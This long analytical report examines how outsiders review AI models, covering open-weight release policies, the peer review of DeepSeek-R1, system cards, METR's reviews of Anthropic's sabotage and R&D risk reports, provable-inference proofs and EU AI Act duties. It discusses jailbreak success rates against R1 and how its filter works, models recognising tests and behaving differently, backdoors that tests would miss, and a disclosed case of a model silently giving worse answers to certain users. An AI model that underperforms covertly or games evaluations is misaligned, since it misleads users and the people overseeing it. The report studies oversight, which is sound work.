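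Tse and colleagues also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor how an open-weight model is used or cut off an attacker. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could reach the same High level it applies to its hosted models. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers would release a model fully only if it remained acceptably safe after malicious fine-tuning. They would release riskier models in stages or to approved users, and withhold those that crossed a red line.

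The closest later counterpart to the gpt-oss review seems to be the testing of Inkling, which the US company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company describes the testing in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Four outside organisations tested the model before release: Scale AI on general misuse, Handshake AI on vulnerable users, FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research on behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company itself fine-tuned versions to stop refusing and found that they gave no help with dangerous tasks beyond what existing open-weight models already gave.

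Outsiders thus did more direct testing of Inkling than of gpt-oss, but Thinking Machines mentions no outside review of its fine-tuning study. That study was also narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the model to comply with harmful requests but not to become better at biology or hacking. The company published its account of the study about two weeks after the weights. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) found the original model card much shorter than those of other US developers. However, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing.

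Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that approved security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI opened its API more widely, and that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not report what the partners found or whether anyone outside the company reviewed how Z.AI tested the model.

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for its own releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will test every open-weight candidate without the safeguards of its hosted service. It will place the model in one of three tiers for each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model less capable than the strongest existing open-weight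 model once it passes the usual safety assessment. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest one needs further analysis and approval. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that reaches the global frontier unless it has documented a sufficient margin below its red lines.

The lowest tier tests marginal risk, so its limit rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model. The red lines at the highest tier set an absolute limit, but outsiders may be unable to check how DeepSeek applies it. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will record its evidence internally. A committee of at least seven people from its own departments approves releases in the upper two tiers, and it invites outside experts only when it considers this necessary.

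## DeepSeek-R1 and peer review by a scientific journal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and described it in a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. The journal Nature then sent the paper to eight specialists and published a revised version on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review. People had already downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Because the model was already public, Nature's reviewers could influence only what DeepSeek wrote about it, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw the company's test plans before it released gpt-oss.

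The reviewers asked whether R1's training data included the questions used to test it or output from OpenAI's models, what else the data contained, and how safe the model was. They also objected to descriptions that made it sound human. Most of DeepSeek's answers are in the long supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

### How R1 learned

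DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own model with 671 billion weights. It gave the model questions with known answers, had it write a group of answers to each one, and scored every answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training then favoured answers that did better than the rest of their group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of one answer, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Aᵢ sets how strongly the training pushes the model towards that answer or, if it is negative, away from it. If four of 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

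The method therefore needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time, as reviewer and computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. This is why the reviewers' questions about V3-Base's training data mattered.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which was good at mathematics but mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. To make R1, the company added training stages in which the model imitates example answers. The largest of these stages used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an earlier version of R1.

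### Had R1 seen the test questions?

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high school students. The competition took place in February 2024 and V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, so the data could have included solutions posted online.

According to its supplement, DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its reference solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek used only competition problems from before 2023. It acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. The same caution should apply to AIME 2024, which also took place before the data's cutoff date.

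Reviewers could not search the training data to check how well the filter had worked. But DeepSeek also supplied results on newer competitions, which are much better evidence.

| | AMC 12, 2024 (out of 150) | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | AMC score + 10 × AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 | 256.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 141.0 | 12.0 | 261.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 98.3 | 3.3 | 131.3 |
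| Average human participant | 61.7 | 6.2 | 123.7 |

Students needed 251.5 in the last column to qualify for the US national olympiad. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, when R1's weights were already public, so R1 cannot have memorised the answers. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the weights released in January without trusting DeepSeek. R1's score fell from 79.8% on AIME 2024 to about 75% on AIME 2025, but the difference is less than one question on a 15-question paper.

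Kambhampati told Science News that it is impossible in general to tell whether a system solves a problem by reasoning or from memory. That claim seems too strong for AIME 2025 if "memory" means remembering the answers. R1 may still have relied on methods it remembered from similar problems, as human competitors do.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This was a reasonable question, because DeepSeek's own results show that copying a stronger model would have been an effective shortcut. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a version of the same model trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6%.

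DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges in the supplement that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them intentionally. If the data does end in July 2024, these answers cannot have come from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released that September.

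The supplement also describes an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. The ordinary version, trained to follow instructions, scored 7.9% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that the method can improve a model that has not been trained on another model's long reasoning, but it is not evidence of what DeepSeek did when it trained R1. The experimental model's AIME 2024 score was also far below R1's 79.8%.

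Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any that a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure but thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. Both judgements seem fair, but somebody outside DeepSeek would have to search the data to settle the question.

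### What DeepSeek disclosed about the data

The supplement gives the size and type of each dataset used to turn V3-Base into R1. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests. It also breaks down the example answers by subject and gives the average length for each. DeepSeek identifies some sources precisely, such as 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces, but describes others vaguely, such as "publicly available textbooks". It says only that V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens came from web pages and e-books.

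Some of the counts in the supplement are unclear. Its summary table appears to include bug-fixing tasks in the 17,000 programming tasks, while the text lists 8,000 bug-fixing tasks in addition to the 17,000. Someone with the full data could resolve this in minutes, but DeepSeek published only a sample. It also released the code that runs the model, but not its training code.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critical commentary, published in Discover Artificial Intelligence, on the R1 study. The critic, who studies AI governance, compares the study to a report of a chemical experiment that does not name the reagents. The supplement lists the quantities of data but not its exact sources, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it contains biases or raises copyright problems. Gebru and colleagues' datasheet includes these questions, and the critic wants developers to publish a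 datasheet with their weights.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, quotes another statement in which DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary datasets under signed agreements with other firms. The supplement mentions no such agreements. The licensed data could include the e-books or could have been used for other models, so the two statements may be compatible, but readers cannot tell whether they are.

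### Safety tests after the release

DeepSeek added details of R1's safety in response to the reviewers. At least some of the evidence is newer than the model. The supplement includes results that DeepSeek recorded in April 2025 from HELM, an independent testing platform.

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the filter it uses on its own service. The filter looks for risky keywords in users' messages and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to retract the answer. The R1 download does not include a working filter, but DeepSeek publishes the instructions it gives V3 and advises other companies to build a similar filter. The jailbreaks in the table below are risky questions that DeepSeek combined with wording meant to get round the model's safeguards.

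| Test | R1 alone | R1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to risky questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| Safety score on HarmBench, a public test (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% |

The middle column is the relevant one for anyone who runs the published weights, and its jailbreak result is very bad. DeepSeek attributes this to the lack of a filter when people run open models on their own computers. This can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek-V3 without the filter gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the jailbreaks. R1 and V3 have the same base model, so the difference must come from their later training.

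DeepSeek also writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. Only 6.6% of its answers to them were unsafe with the filter, but 28.9% were unsafe without it, the highest rate of the six models compared. The reviewers and the editor should have asked DeepSeek to qualify that claim.

The critic thinks the safety evaluation is very thorough but objects that it is static, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek used 2,232 jailbreak templates, but it wrote them in advance and combined them with the questions at random. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal might do better, at least against the filtered version. The tests also don't cover fine-tuning R1 to remove its safeguards, which was the main subject of OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

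Outsiders can check the results for R1 alone by testing the weights on the public benchmarks. They depend on DeepSeek for the filtered results, and the company can change its service at any time.

### "Wait" and "I"

DeepSeek's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), says that R1-Zero developed "numerous powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors" through reinforcement learning. After the reviewers commented, DeepSeek toned down language that described the models as human-like.

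In the supplement, DeepSeek also explains partly why R1 sounds human. The company had found that users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts, so it had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style and used a language model to rewrite more of it the same way. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the style mainly reflects its own design choices.

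That disclosure is useful because a user who reads "Wait, I should check this" might otherwise take it as direct evidence of how R1 thinks. But the Nature paper lists self-reflection among the patterns that emerged in training. As evidence, DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" in R1-Zero's reasoning and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to imitate at this stage, so the change does come from reinforcement learning, but the count would also rise if the model simply wrote more.

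Kambhampati remained unconvinced after the review. He told Science News that the training rewards every token in a correct answer, including those in dead ends, so a high score does not show that the written steps led to the answer. In the formula above, Aᵢ is indeed the same for the whole answer. The written reasoning clearly helps R1 find correct answers, but it is not necessarily an accurate record of what happens inside the network.

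### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1 in the supplement. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek's cost figure covers only the last part of the work. Scientific American puts the cost of the base model at roughly $6 million, about 20 times DeepSeek's figure, although the line under its headline gives $300,000 as the cost of making the model. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out staff, the people who rewrote and checked examples, and the preliminary experiments on a smaller model. It does not appear to include two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned, one that rewarded individual steps of reasoning and one that searched through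 possible answers as a chess program searches through moves.

Reviewers could check the multiplication but had to trust the reported number of hours. The resulting cost figure still helps a laboratory that already has a strong base model estimate what the published method would cost. It is a poor estimate of what a new company would have to spend to produce R1.

### Testing the method elsewhere

Because the weights were public throughout the review, any reviewer with enough hardware could run R1. DeepSeek's example uses 16 H800 chips. Neither Tunstall nor Kambhampati mentions running the model in these interviews. Reviewers could not repeat the training without the data.

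Several other laboratories tried the method on their own models. The supplement cites three follow-up projects, including one by Tunstall's employer, Hugging Face. Tunstall told Scientific American that the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. Reviewers can judge whether DeepSeek's evidence supports its account of R1, but a successful replication shows that the method works for other laboratories, even if DeepSeek left something out of that account.

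When a base model's training data is secret, scores in a replication may rise because the test questions were in that data. This is one explanation for the spurious-reward results that Ettinger and colleagues cite. A replication is more convincing if it uses new questions or a base model whose training data outsiders can search.

DeepSeek also reports that its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve on AIME, and that it saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B shows that size is not the only factor. A failed replication on a small model would be weak evidence that DeepSeek's account of R1 was inaccurate.

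### An editor in charge

Nature argued in an editorial that an exchange managed by an editor improves on a developer's own report because information flows both ways.

The R1 review supports this argument quite well. DeepSeek's answers to the reviewers are public, and its paper now contains unflattering results, such as the jailbreak figures. The review also had an editor, whereas the gpt-oss review had nobody in that role and OpenAI set the terms itself. Kambhampati was also free to criticise the paper in the press.

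But an editor's main power is to refuse publication, and Nature did not use it to obtain the training data. The critic asks how far AI research must be from scientific standards of reproducibility if even a paper in a leading journal has such gaps. This is a strong objection to calling R1 reproducible, but a weaker one to the review as a whole, because the new test results and the replications support the claims about R1's abilities and DeepSeek's method even without the data. The review is much less useful for finding out whether the training data was lawful or whether R1 has a backdoor, since neither test scores nor replications on other models would reveal that.

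The critic also complains that the paper does not say who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content. Peer reviewers could have asked DeepSeek to discuss this but could not have settled it. The critic proposes other measures for this, including independent audits and ethics reviews by people from several disciplines.

Another problem is that the Nature paper appeared about eight months after the preprint. By then DeepSeek had released a newer version, R1-0528, which OpenAI had already used as a comparison when it tested gpt-oss that summer. The paper's safety results are for the January model and may not hold for R1-0528, which has different weights.

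Some of the delay was useful, since in January nobody could have tested R1 on AIME 2025 or known whether other laboratories would succeed with its method. But DeepSeek could have run its safety tests, including the jailbreak tests, before it released the weights. Companies that downloaded R1 during the delay would then have known that they needed a filter.

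## System cards, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anyone with enough hardware could run DeepSeek-R1 and repeat many of the tests in the Nature paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as hosted services. Outsiders can send these models questions, but they cannot examine the weights or confirm that the model behind the service is the one the company tested. For most other facts, they depend on the system card, where the developer reports on the system's tests and safeguards.

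A system card can disclose behaviour that outsiders would be unlikely to discover. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the card Anthropic published for Claude Fable on 9 June 2026 disclosed that a classifier checked for people using Fable to develop leading language models, which the terms of service forbid, and that Fable would perform worse for those users without notifying them. A researcher who got poor answers could easily have mistaken the cause for an ordinary weakness of the model. But readers of the card had to trust that Anthropic had not left out anything similar.

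### Long cards that are hard to compare

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 50 times the length of the cards that Liang and colleagues wrote for their experiment. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, was 28,000 words by the count in Free Systems' *Model Cards*. xAI published its first extensive card only with Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

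Within about a week that September, OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer would have struggled to compare them from their system cards. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards are mostly about benchmark scores, while others give much more space to safety tests or to the decision to release. Developers also choose different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings.

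Test settings can affect a score more than the model does. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. A developer who allows three attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them succeeds would report 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A rival model that solves 75% of the problems on its first attempt would be reported at 75% if its developer allowed only one.

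Claims about safety are even harder to compare. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, but no shared test measures alignment. Anthropic reports that its models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and warns that this lowers confidence in the results. If a developer did not look for this behaviour, its card would lack that warning and seem more reassuring.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. It fell in 2025 partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Companies get credit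 for disclosing a fact whether or not it is reassuring, and the researchers mostly have to rely on what companies report.

### METR reads Anthropic's arguments

A system card describes a model, while a risk report argues for a conclusion about how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic published its first risk report, a pilot, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

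METR, the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, agreed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full and redacted drafts so METR could judge whether the cuts were reasonable. METR also questioned employees in writing and in interviews, which led Anthropic to notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. However, METR had to assume good faith for many claims, and said its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

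METR next reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's report had counted one missing answer as a "no". A small sample seriously weakens such an argument. If none of the 15 people in a hypothetical survey thought a model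 could do their job, the share of all staff who would think so could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR added that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed most of METR's findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that the conclusion does not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

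### Reviewing an argument and building one

In all these reviews, Anthropic chose which dangers to discuss and wrote the first draft of the argument. In May, for example, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research long before it could do all the research itself. The report included no measurement of that speed-up for METR to check.

An evaluator that builds its own argument starts with the question and then asks for the evidence it needs. METR first tried this on a large scale in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

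An evaluator with more access is not necessarily independent. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Its work depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's trustees could have requested an outside review of its August 2026 risk report but had not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed one section for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

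For the section on automated research, METR examined internal records from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published a review of Anthropic's argument and an independent assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. It had much more evidence for the assessment than it was able to publish.

| Subject | What METR examined | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of unreleased models | Anthropic's records of test scores | A chart of scores on a combined index |
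| Training | Computing power and internal measures of progress | The conclusion that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up |
| AI's share of the speed-up | Internal evidence and the views of staff | An estimate of about 80%, without much of the reasoning |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | Internal evidence | The finding that none was obvious, without the analysis |
| Interviews | About 15 employees | Selected remarks |
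| The unreleased models themselves | No access, and METR did not ask for any | No access |

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The review shows why access to the private report mattered. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speed-up was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

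The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made an uncertain estimate sound safely below the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

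In the independent assessment, most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

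acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

The main analysis gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others, which determines whether going from 80% to 90% on a test is a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 60%. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

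The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a recent Anthropic system card had implied about 1.7. With only the public models, a reader could still think Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The newer internal models made that explanation less likely.

Outsiders can also check whether the estimate is plausible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the combined effect of more computing power and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, progress could double only if methods improved three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that staff time and computing power matter equally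 for finding better methods:

output ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple output with the same computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten for individual researchers, after allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 in informal polls. The agreement is weak evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions and Cotra could have reached a different figure from other reasonable assumptions. It still shows that the staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of 2 need not conflict.

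Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of progress, which is twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if such progress is observed or expected and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought that METR's findings showed Anthropic had met it. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that week that it might reach the threshold imminently. In an amended filing of 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. METR's investigation may have influenced that change, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason.

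### Who can check the redacted evidence?

The terms for the November work were better than those for the October review or gpt-oss. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had sole control of its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

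Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says it will therefore give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR's team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

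The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold a method for making a weapon, but it has little to do with how fast a company's research is going. Anthropic justified the November redactions differently, saying the information could accelerate other developers. This is also a safety argument, because publishing a chart that shows which training method gives the largest gains would speed up the competition that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked companies to slow down. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and Anthropic decides what to remove. An overall rate of progress helps competitors much less than a method does, though readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind.

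METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that researchers cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgements, because they do not yet have a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A field with established methods can more safely rely on one qualified examiner. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting any assessment at all, and thinks the US Congress should demand the full report.

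A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the omitted information. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic's argument about competitors is weaker here, since a committee or a regulator could read a document without publishing it, an option White does not discuss. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without wider disclosure.

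### How to prove which model answered

For some claims, a developer may be able to replace trust with a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model wrote a particular response without revealing its weights. A developer could use this kind of proof in a safety test as follows:

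1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. Like a hash, it ties the developer to those exact weights, and it does not disclose them.
2. The evaluator then chooses the questions. Because the commitment came first, the developer cannot switch to a model prepared for them.
3. The model answers, and the developer's software produces a proof for each answer.
4. The evaluator checks the proofs against the commitment, grades the answers and publishes the score.
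5. Users who later receive a response can ask for a proof against the same commitment, which confirms that they are using the tested weights.

The evaluator can check a calculation with far less work than repeating it all would take. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a server returns C as the product of W and X. The evaluator picks a random list of numbers r and compares W(Xr) with Cr. The two must match if C is right.

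If W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the server claims 51 in place of 50. With r = (2, 3), Xr is (28, 38) and W(Xr) is (104, 236), but multiplying the server's table by r gives (104, 239), which exposes the error. For tables of 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, and the check takes about three million. A wrong table can pass only if multiplying by r happens to cancel the error, which is extremely unlikely when r is drawn from a large enough set of numbers. In this example the evaluator needs to see W. Systems such as FlashProve use more elaborate cryptography so that the evaluator can run a similar check using only the commitment.

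*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Commitment that a user downloads | 6.5 megabytes |
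| Producing proofs, on one H100 processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Extra computing compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

At these speeds, a test of 1,000 such requests would take about 2.6 hours to prove and 4.7 hours to check, so time is no great obstacle to proving a modest test. Earlier systems were far slower. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for a model with eight billion weights, although that was on a single processor core.

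Proving every answer in a public service would cost too much. A provider could instead answer first and learn afterwards which responses it has to prove. If it had used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, the chance that 50 random checks would all miss this is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This would only work if the ordinary software gave the same output as the proving software, which small rounding differences could prevent.

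According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, it is feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. With such proof, an auditor could confirm that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff.

### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that committed weights produced an answer to a given input, but not that the test was a good one. The proof would still be valid if the questions had been in the training data, if the evaluator had failed to bring out a dangerous ability, if the model had recognised the test and behaved differently, or if the model had a backdoor.

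The commitment also has to cover everything that affects the answer, which in a hosted service can include hidden instructions, filters and other software around the model. A company could degrade its answers to certain users, without changing the weights, by having a classifier change the instructions for those users. A proof about the weights alone would not reveal this.

FlashProve itself needs further checking. Pogorelec explains that its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. They do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the software that produces the proofs. A bug there should not cause a sound checker to accept a false claim, but it could leak information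 about the weights that the developer of a model wants to keep secret.

Such proofs could have settled only a small part of the November dispute. Anthropic could commit to each internal model on the day staff received it and later prove its benchmark scores, so readers would not have to trust the records behind METR's chart. No such proof exists for an employee's account of why research sped up, or for METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

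## The EU AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models

The developers in the earlier cases mostly chose what to document and whom to show it to, but the EU AI Act sets minimum documentation for general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The duties fall on the provider that offers such a model on the EU market, usually its developer. Most of the required documents are for regulators, and the public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

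### Who is entitled to what

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the rule, a provider must:

- write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
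- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Annex XI of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models prepare for regulators, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation they prepare for companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

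| Information | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, licence, design and number of weights | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Summary |
| How the provider chose the data and checked it for bias | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Training method and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | Not required | Not required |
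| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Test results | Yes, in most detail for models with systemic risk | Not required | Not required |

A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause serious, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also describe how they tested them, including any attempts to attack them, and how each model's software components fit together.

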